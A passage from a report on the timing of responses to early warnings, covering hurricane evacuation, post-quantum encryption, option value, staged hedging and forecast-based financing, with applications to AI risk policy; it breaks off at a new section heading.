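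Officials who need less time to respond can wait for better forecasts. Regnier estimated that reducing the decision lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) later used US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, in some regions where officials need 48 to 72 hours, each six-hour reduction can cut false alarms by more than 10 percent. If each of the four six-hour reductions from 72 to 48 hours cut false alarms by 10 percent, they would fall by about a third in total.

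A faster response makes more precise warnings usable, and it can be a better investment than improving the forecasts. In *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel compared the two for a storm with a 15 percent chance of striking and an expected strength in the upper half of category 1, the weakest hurricane category. Cutting evacuation time by 30 percent reduced the expected total cost by about 12 percent, while cutting the error in the forecast track by the same proportion reduced it by only about 3 percent. They caution that this does not settle where to invest, because they did not know what either improvement would cost and a 30 percent gain may be much harder to achieve in one than in the other.

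### The window for action

Aid organisations face a similar choice when they decide whether to send money or supplies before a disaster. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, surveyed 28 people who work on such aid schemes and interviewed six. They describe a window for action that opens when the forecast becomes confident enough and closes when too little time is left for the response.

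Suppose a response takes three days and the forecast becomes certain enough to act on five days before the event. The organisation then has two days in which to start. If the response takes five days and the forecast becomes certain enough only three days ahead, the organisation will have enough evidence too late to complete the response. Thompson and Gibbins call this an "anticipation gap".

The confidence needed to justify a response depends on its cost-loss ratio. In the running example, the 28 percent chance of harm after an alarm is enough to justify an early response costing $12 billion. If that response cost $30 billion, it would require a probability of 33 percent, so the same alarm would be too weak to justify it. By the time stronger evidence arrived, only the late response would still be possible.

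Thompson and Gibbins describe three ways to close the gap, including responding faster and taking only measures that an organisation can finish in the time available. Automatic triggers, plans written in advance and supplies stored near where they will be needed can all speed up a response. Until recently, tropical cyclones mostly fell into the gap, but aid organisations have opened a short window by speeding up their procedures. They still often have only two or three days to act.

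Another way is to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. Thompson and Gibbins recommend this for cheap measures that people are unlikely to regret, such as public awareness programmes. For an expensive measure, the extra false alarms could do more harm than the gap.

The third way is to improve the forecasts, which can take a long time. Masters (2010), in *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times*, reported that the National Hurricane Center would start issuing hurricane warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24, after its forecasts of storm tracks had improved by more than 50 percent over two decades.

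Better forecasts are a less dependable option for AI because forecasters have no long record of past cases to learn from. Faster responses and cheap early measures don't require such a record. The window for a useful warning also differs between responses to the same danger. The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra came in time for OpenAI to fix the model, but such short notice would be useless for a law or treaty.

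### Replacing encryption before quantum computers arrive

In cryptography, some responses take so long that only an early warning can help. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that now protects much of the internet. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace this encryption before such computers exist, and earlier still if their data must stay secret for a long time.

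Mosca's inequality shows when they are too late. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

The secrecy period counts because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted data today and store it until a quantum computer can read it. The organisation will keep sending data under the old encryption until the replacement is complete in y years, and the last of that data must stay secret for another x years.

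Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to replace its encryption. If it starts now and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years, records from the first two years of the replacement will no longer be sensitive. But anyone who copied records from the next three years will be able to read them while they are still sensitive. To protect them all, the hospital should have started three years ago.

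In this report's terms, z is the lead time, and x + y is the time the response needs to protect all the data. A precise warning, such as a public demonstration of a quantum computer breaking a real key, would come 15 years too late for the hospital. Even if the hospital could replace its encryption overnight, it would still need to do so 10 years before the quantum computer arrived.

The warning does not have to give an exact date. *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC*, a guide for companies, cites expert surveys and research suggesting that the breakthrough could plausibly come within 10 to 15 years. It adds that a large company might easily take several years to replace its encryption. If the hospital expected the breakthrough in 10 to 15 years, it would have reason to start at once, because any date before year 15 would expose some of its records. The uncertainty would matter more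 to an organisation that needed only 12 years in total, since it might or might not have time to spare. The estimate may already be out of date, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the time left before such a computer as shrinking.

### HAWK and the value of a late warning

The inequality gives a different answer for some digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. A forger must be able to break the signature when the browser checks it, so copying it to break later doesn't help. For this use, x is close to zero, and only the replacement time y matters. If nobody uses the signature scheme yet, y is close to zero too.

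HAWK was in that position. It was one of several signature schemes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering for standards to withstand quantum computers. On May 14, NIST announced that HAWK had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

Researchers already had an early, vague warning about HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign. A message in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes a statement that a primary challenge for both would be to understand their "relatively novel security assumptions" more fully. This gave researchers a reason to examine both schemes closely but did not show that either was weak.

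The precise warning came on July 28, when Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found while working with one researcher. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version, it reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

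*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) left little room for doubt about the attack, because it proved that recovering a HAWK key reduces to solving a known mathematical problem of about half the size. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the public announcement, about 17 hours later according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June, so they had longer than 17 hours to consider it.

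Even so, the response took weeks at most and very little work compared with replacing a scheme already in use. No company had to change its software, and NIST still had other candidates. In the two-signal model, the late response here averts nearly all of the loss, so an early response adds little. An early response could also have done harm. If NIST had rejected every scheme with novel assumptions in May, it would have lost SQIsign as well, even though the attack on HAWK does not affect it.

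If companies had spent ten years building HAWK into browsers, payment systems and other devices, replacing it after the same attack would have been slow and expensive. A late warning was good enough because NIST publishes candidates for review before anyone deploys them. Testing an AI model before release has a similar benefit.

The same announcement included a finding about the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher already in use almost everywhere. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version that Anthropic studied. Claude Mythos Preview made the best previous attacks on a weakened, seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, since it assumes that the attacker can have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, and it does not break the full cipher. It is only weak evidence that AES will ever fail, so replacing AES because of it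 would make little sense. But a practical attack on full AES would be a much worse late warning than the attack on HAWK, because billions of people would depend on the cipher while engineers replaced it. Anthropic suggests that researchers work out in advance how to respond if a model finds such a flaw.

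## Acting now or waiting: irreversibility and option value

If engineers replaced AES today and AES turned out never to fail, nobody could recover the money spent on replacing it. In cases like this, waiting to learn more has a value of its own. Economists worked out how to measure that value in the 1970s, while studying decisions about wilderness.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land when development is permanent and the future benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the uncertain benefits with their average and picked the option with the highest total. Fisher admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that he did this too.

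An invented example shows what that method misses. Developing a valley is worth 60 in this period and 60 in the next. Leaving it wild is worth 50 in this period and, with equal probability, either 90 or 10 in the next. The planner will learn which before deciding again.

On average, the wild valley will be worth 50 in the next period, less than the 60 it would be worth if developed. A planner who looks only at averages therefore expects to develop it, either now or later. Developing now gives 120 and developing later gives 110, so the planner develops now.

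A planner who expects to learn can do better. If the wild valley turns out to be worth 90, the planner keeps it, and if it turns out to be worth 10, the planner develops it for 60. The average of 90 and 60 is 75. Adding the 50 from this period gives 125, so waiting is better than developing now.

The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 110 to 125. Arrow and Fisher called this gain of 15 the quasi-option value. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depended on people's dislike of risk, which plays no part here because every figure in the example is a plain average. Like the value of any information to a single decision-maker, quasi-option value can't be negative. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of being able to postpone an investment, which works like a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

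Quasi-option value can be zero. If the wild valley were going to be worth either 55 or 45, the planner would develop it in the next period whatever the news, so the news would be worth nothing. Quasi-option value may also be positive but too small to justify waiting. If development were worth 70 in this period instead of 60, developing now would give 130, and waiting would be a mistake despite the quasi-option value of 15.

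### Two irreversibilities

In the valley, only development is permanent, but when the decision is about a danger, both acting and waiting can have permanent consequences. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that these consequences favor opposite choices. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the cost if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But waiting may permanently damage a lake or a forest, which is a reason to act.

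The running example can show both effects. After an alarm, the government can spend $12 billion at once and avert 90 percent of the loss, or wait for conclusive intelligence and avert only 30 percent. Now suppose that the late response might work better than that, and that the government might recover some of the cost of acting early if the intelligence shows there was no danger. The table gives the average saving from acting at once minus the average saving from waiting, in billions of dollars:

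| Share of loss the late response averts | No cost recovered | Half recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8.16 | +12.48 | +16.80 |
| 70% | −3.04 | +1.28 | +5.60 |
| 90% | −8.64 | −4.32 | 0 |

A minus sign means waiting is better. If the government can recover none of the cost of its response, waiting becomes better once the late response averts more than about 59 percent of the loss. If the late response averts 70 percent, acting at once becomes better once the government can recover about 35 percent of the cost. In the bottom right corner the timing makes no difference, because waiting does no harm and a needless response costs nothing in the end.

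Different measures against the same danger belong in different columns. The protections on Claude Opus 4 are closer to the right-hand side because they can be removed, while a vaccine factory that turns out to be unnecessary is closer to the left.

#### A pollutant that builds up

Pindyck works through a case in which harm accumulates while the government waits. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment costs society $20 a year, and 2 percent of the stock decays annually. In ten years the government will learn whether the yearly cost per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, and the two are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4 percent, ending emissions now averts $2.5 billion of damage, so the policy has a net benefit of $0.5 billion in a conventional analysis.

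But a government that waits will adopt the policy only if the cost turns out to be $30. Waiting saves an average of $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government spends the money later or not at all. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1 percent of the pollutant decays each year, the extra pollution costs $1.492 billion and acting now is better by $162 million.

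Pindyck attributes this reversal to the damage being less reversible. But slower decay also makes each ton more harmful in total, which raises the damage the policy can avert from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. If the yearly cost per ton fell enough to bring that total back to $2.5 billion, waiting would again be better by $87 million. In this model, permanence favours early action only because it increases the damage done by waiting.

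With the original 2 percent decay, acting now also becomes better than waiting if the government can cancel the policy in year ten and recover more than about 75 percent of the $2 billion.

More surprisingly, greater doubt about the harm can favour waiting. If the future cost per ton will be either $0 or $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million. The lower figure causes this change by making early adoption a bigger waste. The higher figure doesn't affect the comparison, because a government that learned of it would adopt the policy in year ten anyway. This result depends on the average staying the same. A warning that adds a worse possibility without a better one raises the average, which favours acting.

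### Protect or wait

Waiting can also make the response more expensive, as it does for a port in the path of a hurricane. The rule "prepare if C < pL" treats a decision not to prepare as final, but the port can look at the next forecast and decide again. Regnier and Harr therefore have their decision-maker choose between preparing and waiting every six hours, when a new forecast comes out.

Such a problem can be solved by working backwards from the last date. Waiting is no longer possible then, so the static rule gives the best choice for each possible forecast. The average cost of those choices is the cost of waiting on the date before, and the same step can be repeated back to the present.

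Suppose an unprepared port will lose 100 if a hurricane strikes. Today the chance of a strike is 30 percent and preparing costs 20. Tomorrow is the last chance to prepare, and preparing then will cost 30. Tomorrow's forecast will put the chance of a strike at either 60 percent (with probability 0.4) or 10 percent (with probability 0.6).

If the probability is 60 percent tomorrow, the port should prepare, at a cost of 30. If it is 10 percent, the port should not prepare, and its average loss is 10. The average cost of waiting is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18, which is less than the 20 it costs to prepare today, so the port should wait. Under the static rule, it would prepare today, because 20 is less than the average loss of 30 if it never prepares. If preparing tomorrow cost more than 35, the port should prepare today.

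*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) applied this method to examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, using a model of storm movement based on past hurricanes. Planning for better forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8 percent compared with applying the static rule afresh each time. The saving depends on how quickly a user's costs rise.

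To use the method, the port has to know how much tomorrow's forecast is likely to differ from today's. It can estimate that from records of past storms, but a government waiting for better evidence about AI has to guess how much it will learn and when.

### Does expecting to learn justify more caution?

People sometimes infer from option value that society should be more careful about an irreversible harm when science is improving than when it expects to learn nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for irreversible, all-or-nothing choices. The more someone expects to learn, the weaker the case for committing now. Publishing the weights of an AI model is close to such a choice, since nobody can recall the copies.

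Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much of a chemical to use or how widely to deploy a technology. The lesson still holds for these choices in one of Epstein's examples, where a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now.

Expecting better information does not always justify saving more, even though spending is irreversible in the sense that it leaves less for later. Someone who will soon know more about which investments are good can expect to earn more on each dollar saved. That makes saving more attractive, but it also means that a smaller sum will pay for the same retirement. Epstein shows that the overall effect can be to save either more or less.

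His general theorem concerns how the future benefit of doing slightly more of something today depends on the probabilities assigned to different states of the world. If that benefit is a convex function of the probabilities (one that curves upward), expecting better information later always justifies doing more today, and if it is concave, always less. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular risk and information.

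#### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, examined when the simple lesson holds for a substance that might be toxic. People use the substance in two periods, and scientists learn more about its toxicity in between. Any damage comes in the second period and is proportional to the amount that has built up. The prospect of better science justifies using less in the first period only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion.

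Both terms describe the shape of the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. Absolute risk aversion measures how fast its value falls, and therefore how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence measures how strongly people respond to a riskier future by saving more. In terms of the derivatives of v:

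absolute risk aversion A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence P = −v‴/v″

The condition is P > 2A, which compares two effects of better science. First, society will be able to use more of the substance if it proves safe and less if it proves toxic, so people can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. The strength of this wealth effect depends on A. Second, future use will depend on what scientists find, which makes the future more variable. Prudent people prepare for that by consuming less today, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on P.

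For a common type of utility function, whether the condition holds depends only on relative risk aversion, γ, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by consumption, c. These functions keep γ constant, so A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, and P exceeds 2A only when γ is below 1. When γ is exactly 1, expecting to learn makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that it would have to be around 30 to explain the high returns on shares, so the condition could easily fail.

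They then added irreversibility by assuming that the stock of the substance can't fall faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut first-period use from 10 to 4 without this limit and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, better information increased use without the limit. With the limit, the two effects worked against each other, and slightly better information sometimes reduced use and sometimes increased it.

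The condition on prudence gives a definite answer when the risk is small or the damage has only two possible sizes, but for most utility functions and other kinds of risk, the answer can go either way. The type of irreversibility also matters. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by Charles Kolstad in which a government can't relax its emission controls once it has imposed them, so expecting to learn more is a reason for weaker controls now.

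Other economists think the simple lesson holds more often than this suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it applies whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) still concludes that the prescription has a "weak economic basis" because of the other effects involved.

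Whether the prospect of learning strengthens the case for caution is a separate question from whether caution is worthwhile, so none of this is an argument against responding to early warnings. In the running example, the government should act at once because the late response is much weaker, even though the prospect of conclusive intelligence is, if anything, a reason to wait. Someone who argues for early action on AI therefore needs to show what would be lost by waiting. It isn't enough to point out that the harm is irreversible and that knowledge will improve.

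### Where the information comes from

All these models assume that information arrives by itself between one decision and the next. But information about a new technology may arrive only if people use it, in which case holding back also delays the information.

#### Learning from the passage of time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone is enough. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may also have seriously harmful uses. If these emerge, which they treat as a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

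If the danger is real, it emerges at the same average rate however many sectors use the technology, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger is real. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

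Society learns just as quickly without adopting the technology, so it makes sense to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others as confidence grows. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

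In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years' delay matters less. For smaller harms, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

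Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They present the model as a first attempt and acknowledge that society might learn something from early use, or that early use might increase the risk.

#### Learning only from use

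Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, society can discover a technology's harm in the first period only if people are using it, so if nobody adopts it, society knows no more in the second period than in the first. If half of the possible users adopt a harmful technology, there is a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm.

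Suppose that full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that there is a 35 percent chance the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. The expected damage is 1.05 per period, so a planner who will learn nothing should not adopt. But if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully, because the first period reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. The planner loses 0.05 on average in that period. There is a 65 percent chance that the technology is safe, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period. The average gain over both periods is 0.60.

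If adoption is irreversible, the planner should still try the technology, but on a smaller scale, at about 46 percent of full adoption. The average gain is only 0.10 because the planner may be stuck with a harmful technology. If the chance of harm is 40 percent, the planner should not adopt at all. At 30 percent, a planner who will learn nothing should adopt fully, while one who can learn from use should start at about 58 percent of full adoption.

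Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives even if no one adopts the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this kind of learning. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with learning nothing. An optimistic planner expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimistic one expects the reverse.

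| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from use | More adoption | Less if optimistic, more if moderately pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Some AI dangers are easier to learn about in the lab than others. Before the public had access, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA-synthesis checks. Tests like that depend on the model behaving the same way after release. Gans thinks they work less well for harms that depend on how people respond, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless in a short trial but gradually changes how its users behave.

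Learning from use is poorly suited to the gravest dangers. His model assumes that society can stop using a technology once it discovers a harm, which limits the damage to one period. If the first clear evidence that AI can help cause an epidemic is an epidemic, stopping afterwards recovers very little. Laboratory trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues are valuable because they produce evidence without exposing the public. But someone has to pay for these trials, so a government that simply waits may not get them.

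#### Learning from both

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that society learns both as a technology expands and as time passes. Some side effects show up only after many people have used the technology for long enough, and expansion is irreversible. The firm that controls the technology may know more than the regulator, and it may bear too little of the harm or keep too much of the gain.

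They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes without penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. Under any cap, the firm might use its private knowledge against the public, but in the model the firm is always keener to expand than society is. If it stays below the cap, it must have seen something bad enough to deter even a firm that cares little about the harm, so society would want it to slow down too. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator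 would never have reason to abandon later.

Going slowly has a further benefit if people can use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention safety research, vaccines and new laws, and show that their result still holds when such work gradually reduces the danger. They don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. How strongly the lack of harm counts as evidence of safety depends on whether a real danger would have caused harm by now. If helping a novice cause an epidemic takes a more capable model than any built so far, the absence of such an epidemic would be likely whether or not the danger was real, and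 would be little evidence about future models.

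## Cheap preparation and staged responses

Besides responding in full or doing nothing, the government in the running example could buy a hedge, a limited measure that makes a later full response faster, cheaper or more effective. If the forecast is alarming, for example, it could spend $2 billion on training outbreak teams and signing contracts with mask makers, and then wait for the intelligence.

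### What a hedge is worth

Suppose the hedge lets the late response prevent 70 percent of the loss instead of 30 percent. The hedge prevents nothing by itself, and the late response still costs 12.

Of the 1,000 governments in the example, 250 hear an alarm. If each of them hedges, they spend 500 in total. The danger is real for 70 of them, and each of those saves 58 (70 minus 12) when the intelligence arrives, or 4,060 in all. Another 30 governments face a real danger but hear no alarm. They can use only the weaker late response, which saves 18 each, or 540 in all. After subtracting the 500 spent on hedging, the net saving is 4,100, or 4.10 per government.

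| Plan | Average saving, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Hedge after an alarm, then respond in full to the intelligence | 4.10 |
| Respond in full after an alarm, otherwise rely on the intelligence | 3.84 |
| Always hedge, then respond in full to the intelligence | 3.80 |
| Wait for the intelligence without hedging | 1.80 |

Hedging after an alarm is better than responding in full because the 180 governments with a false alarm waste 2 each instead of 12. However, the 70 with a real danger avert 70 percent of the loss instead of 90. If the hedge cost more than about 3, responding in full would be better.

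A government that hedges is relying on the late intelligence to arrive in time. If it did so in only half of cases, hedging after an alarm would be worth 1.80, while responding in full would be worth 3.57. Hedging is the better choice only if the intelligence arrives in time in more than about 94 percent of cases. Few warnings about AI misuse are likely to be that dependable, so hedging is a poor substitute for early action if the first conclusive sign of the danger could be the harm itself.

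A cheap hedge also makes the forecast less valuable. For a government that already has good intelligence, the hedge reduces the value the forecast adds from 2.04 to 0.30, because the government could hedge without a forecast and do nearly as well.

### When the warning adds nothing

To see what the forecast contributes to the decision to hedge, set the full early response aside, as if it were politically impossible. If the danger is real, the hedge averts an extra 40. It is therefore worth at most 40 times the probability of harm, which depends on what the government has heard:

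| What the government has heard | Probability of harm | Most it should pay for the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was silent | 4% | 1.6 |
| It has no forecast | 10% | 4.0 |
| The forecast raised the alarm | 28% | 11.2 |

The government should buy the hedge whether or not there is an alarm if it costs less than 1.6, and should not buy it even after an alarm if it costs more than 11.2. In both cases the forecast adds nothing, because it cannot change the decision. The forecast adds the most value, 1.80, when the hedge costs 4, the price at which a government without a forecast would be indifferent between always hedging and never hedging. At that price, either of those policies is worth 1.80, while hedging only after an alarm is worth 3.60.

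People who call for early action on uncertain dangers often recommend "no-regret" measures. By this calculation, those measures are worth taking without any warning. A hedge costing 1 was already worth buying, so a new alarm adds little to the case for it, and a government that waited for the alarm would do worse on average (4.35) than one that hedged at once (4.80). Early warnings matter most for preparation that is too expensive to buy without a warning but still much cheaper than the full response.

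"No warning" here means no warning beyond whatever led the government to put the danger at 10 percent. If earlier testimony or research raised that figure from 1 percent, its effect is already included. At 1 percent, the hedge would be worth only 0.4.

### General and specific hedges

The calculation assumes that the hedge works against whatever form the harm takes. Trained staff, monitoring and legal powers to act in an emergency come close to meeting this assumption, but a stockpile of vaccine against one virus is useless if the attacker chooses another.

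Suppose the danger could take four equally likely forms, and a specific hedge raises the late response from 30 to 70 percent against only one of them. After an alarm, there is a 7 percent chance that the danger is real and takes that form, so the hedge is worth at most 2.8. A general hedge that raises the late response only to 50 percent, but against all four forms, is worth up to 5.6. The specific hedge is better only when the government is more than 50 percent sure of the form. General hedges are therefore the better choice after an early warning that leaves the form open, and specific ones become worthwhile as the warning gets more precise.

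In 2008, a seasonal forecast predicted unusually heavy rain in West Africa but could not show where floods would occur. *Climate information for humanitarian agencies* (Coughlan de Perez and Mason, 2014) describes how the Red Cross brought in relief supplies from other continents and stored them at regional offices as a general hedge. Staff then used short-range forecasts to decide where to send them. *Climate forecasts in disaster management* (Braman, van Aalst and colleagues) reports that supplies reached flood victims within days, compared with weeks in previous years. The evidence comes partly from interviews with the disaster managers involved. Because the floods did happen, the case shows what the hedge can gain but not how often it would be wasted.

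General hedges can also be useful when the danger never arrives. If outbreak teams cost 3 but save 1.5 in ordinary flu seasons, their net cost is 1.5, which is low enough to justify having them even when there has been no warning.

### Measures that buy information

Some preparation improves the next signal rather than the response. After an alarm in the running example, the government could commission an investigation that settles whether the danger is real while the early response is still possible. If the government would otherwise respond in full, the investigation is worth up to 8.64, because it avoids wasting 12 in the 72 percent of cases where the alarm is false. Repeating the laboratory trial of novices with current AI models would be one such investigation, though it would leave some doubt.

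Monitoring can also make the late signal more likely to arrive in time. This is worth more to a government that has prepared, because timely intelligence is of limited use when only a weak response is ready. Raising the chance of timely intelligence from 50 to 100 percent adds 0.90 if the government has no hedge and no forecast, but 2.30 if it hedges after alarms.

### Forecast-based financing

Aid organisations have turned much of this reasoning into a working procedure, after seeing how slowly money arrived without one. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed 11 months of early warnings. Donors had provided only 47 percent of the money requested during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the famine declaration, they had provided more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that aid agencies had nearly doubled the amount they said they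 needed.

*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), which recounts this case, attributes such delays to long debates over what to do, donors' discomfort with uncertain events and the lack of anyone responsible for acting. The paper proposes deciding what to do before the forecast arrives. An organisation first lists possible actions and removes those it couldn't finish in the lead time. It then gives each remaining action a threshold, the forecast probability at which someone must carry it out. A fund set aside in advance releases the money when the forecast reaches the threshold, and written procedures name the action, its cost and the person responsible.

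To set the threshold, the organisation looks at past forecasts and counts how often acting at that probability would have been right. The action is worthwhile if

loss averted per hit × hits > cost of acting × (hits + false alarms) + extra cost of acting in vain × false alarms

The last term covers costs that arise only when no disaster follows, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or damage to the organisation's reputation. Without this term, the condition is that V(early) is positive.

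In one set of British flood advisories, 9 out of 36 preceded a flood. At that rate, an action is worthwhile if it costs less than 25 percent of the loss it averts. If acting in vain costs an extra 10 percent of that loss, the limit falls to 17.5 percent. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70 percent of alerts were right, the only feasible action would be to raise awareness. That threshold suits an action costing 70 percent of the loss it averts, but it would rule out many cheaper actions whose expected benefits are several times their cost.

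The fund must also be large enough to pay for false alarms. In the running example, hedging after every alarm costs an average of 0.50 per government, of which 0.36 is spent on dangers that never materialise. An organisation that budgets for this can treat a false alarm as an expected expense.

#### A pilot in Bangladesh

In July 2020, the United Nations tested such a scheme along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The first of its two triggers was a ten-day forecast giving a more than 50 percent chance of a flood flow seen about once in five years. After it went off on July 4, the World Food Programme (WFP) chose the districts to help and began phoning 40,000 poor households to check their details, without telling them that a flood was coming. The second trigger, a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, went off on July 11 and released the money.

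WFP sent cash to 23,434 households, more than half of them on July 14, three days before the forecast peak at the main river gauge. According to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*, each payment was equal to $53, or about two weeks' food. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak. The phone calls would have cost little if the flood had not come, and without them WFP could not have paid so many people within days.

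In *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 9,000 households about three months later. Children in households selected for the cash were 5 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. In a second survey, these households recalled being 62 percent less likely to have gone a whole day without food during the flood. They had also been more likely to evacuate people and livestock.

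The evaluation was not randomised. The comparison group came from the same lists but had no working account with the mobile-payment company WFP used, and its members were slightly less educated. The results compare cash with no cash, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Because the flood was one of the worst in decades, the pilot could not test what happens after a false alarm.

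#### A weaker event in Peru

An earlier Red Cross pilot in Peru came closer to testing that. It prepared for the 2015–16 El Niño, part of a recurring warming of the Pacific that had caused disastrous floods in northern Peru in 1982–83 and 1997–98. At the lowest seasonal danger level, which included a 10 percent chance of an "extraordinary" El Niño, the plan called for community brigades and local warning systems. The middle level added first-aid equipment, drinking water for 2,000 families and repairs to 300 houses. The highest level, which included a 20 percent chance, added temporary housing for 100 families. Evacuation required a short-range forecast of very heavy rain or flooding.

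Forecasts crossed a low-probability threshold in November and medium-probability ones in January, but El Niño was not strong in Peru. The German Red Cross's *Forecast-based Financing* (2016) acknowledges that some actions were in vain but describes most as beneficial in the long run, since the houses were sturdier and the volunteers trained. The organisers made this judgement themselves, before the planned impact study.

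#### Ready, set, go

Both pilots spread their response over several dates, like the "Ready-Set-Go" scheme that Coughlan de Perez and Mason describe. When a seasonal forecast shows a raised risk, organisations "get ready" by updating plans and training volunteers. When a medium-range forecast narrows down the area, they "get set" by warning particular regions and preparing locally. When a short-range forecast shows the event is close, they "go", for example by evacuating people.

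The measures cost more as the forecasts become more certain, so each forecast has to justify only the next step. In Kenya, for instance, latrines help prevent disease after heavy rain. Climate projections justify teaching people how to build flood-proof latrines, a seasonal forecast justifies supplying the materials, and a short-range forecast justifies telling people to reinforce the latrines they have.

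Even a well-designed scheme may take a long time to show a benefit. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) simulated many possible sequences of hazards and seasonal forecasts, and found that more than a decade could plausibly pass before users could be fairly confident of being better off than without the forecasts. A seasonal forecast can be tested only once a year, and a few unlucky years can hide its value. In the running example, where 72 percent of alarms are false, there is a 37 percent chance that the first three will all be false.

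### Preparing for AI without knowing the date

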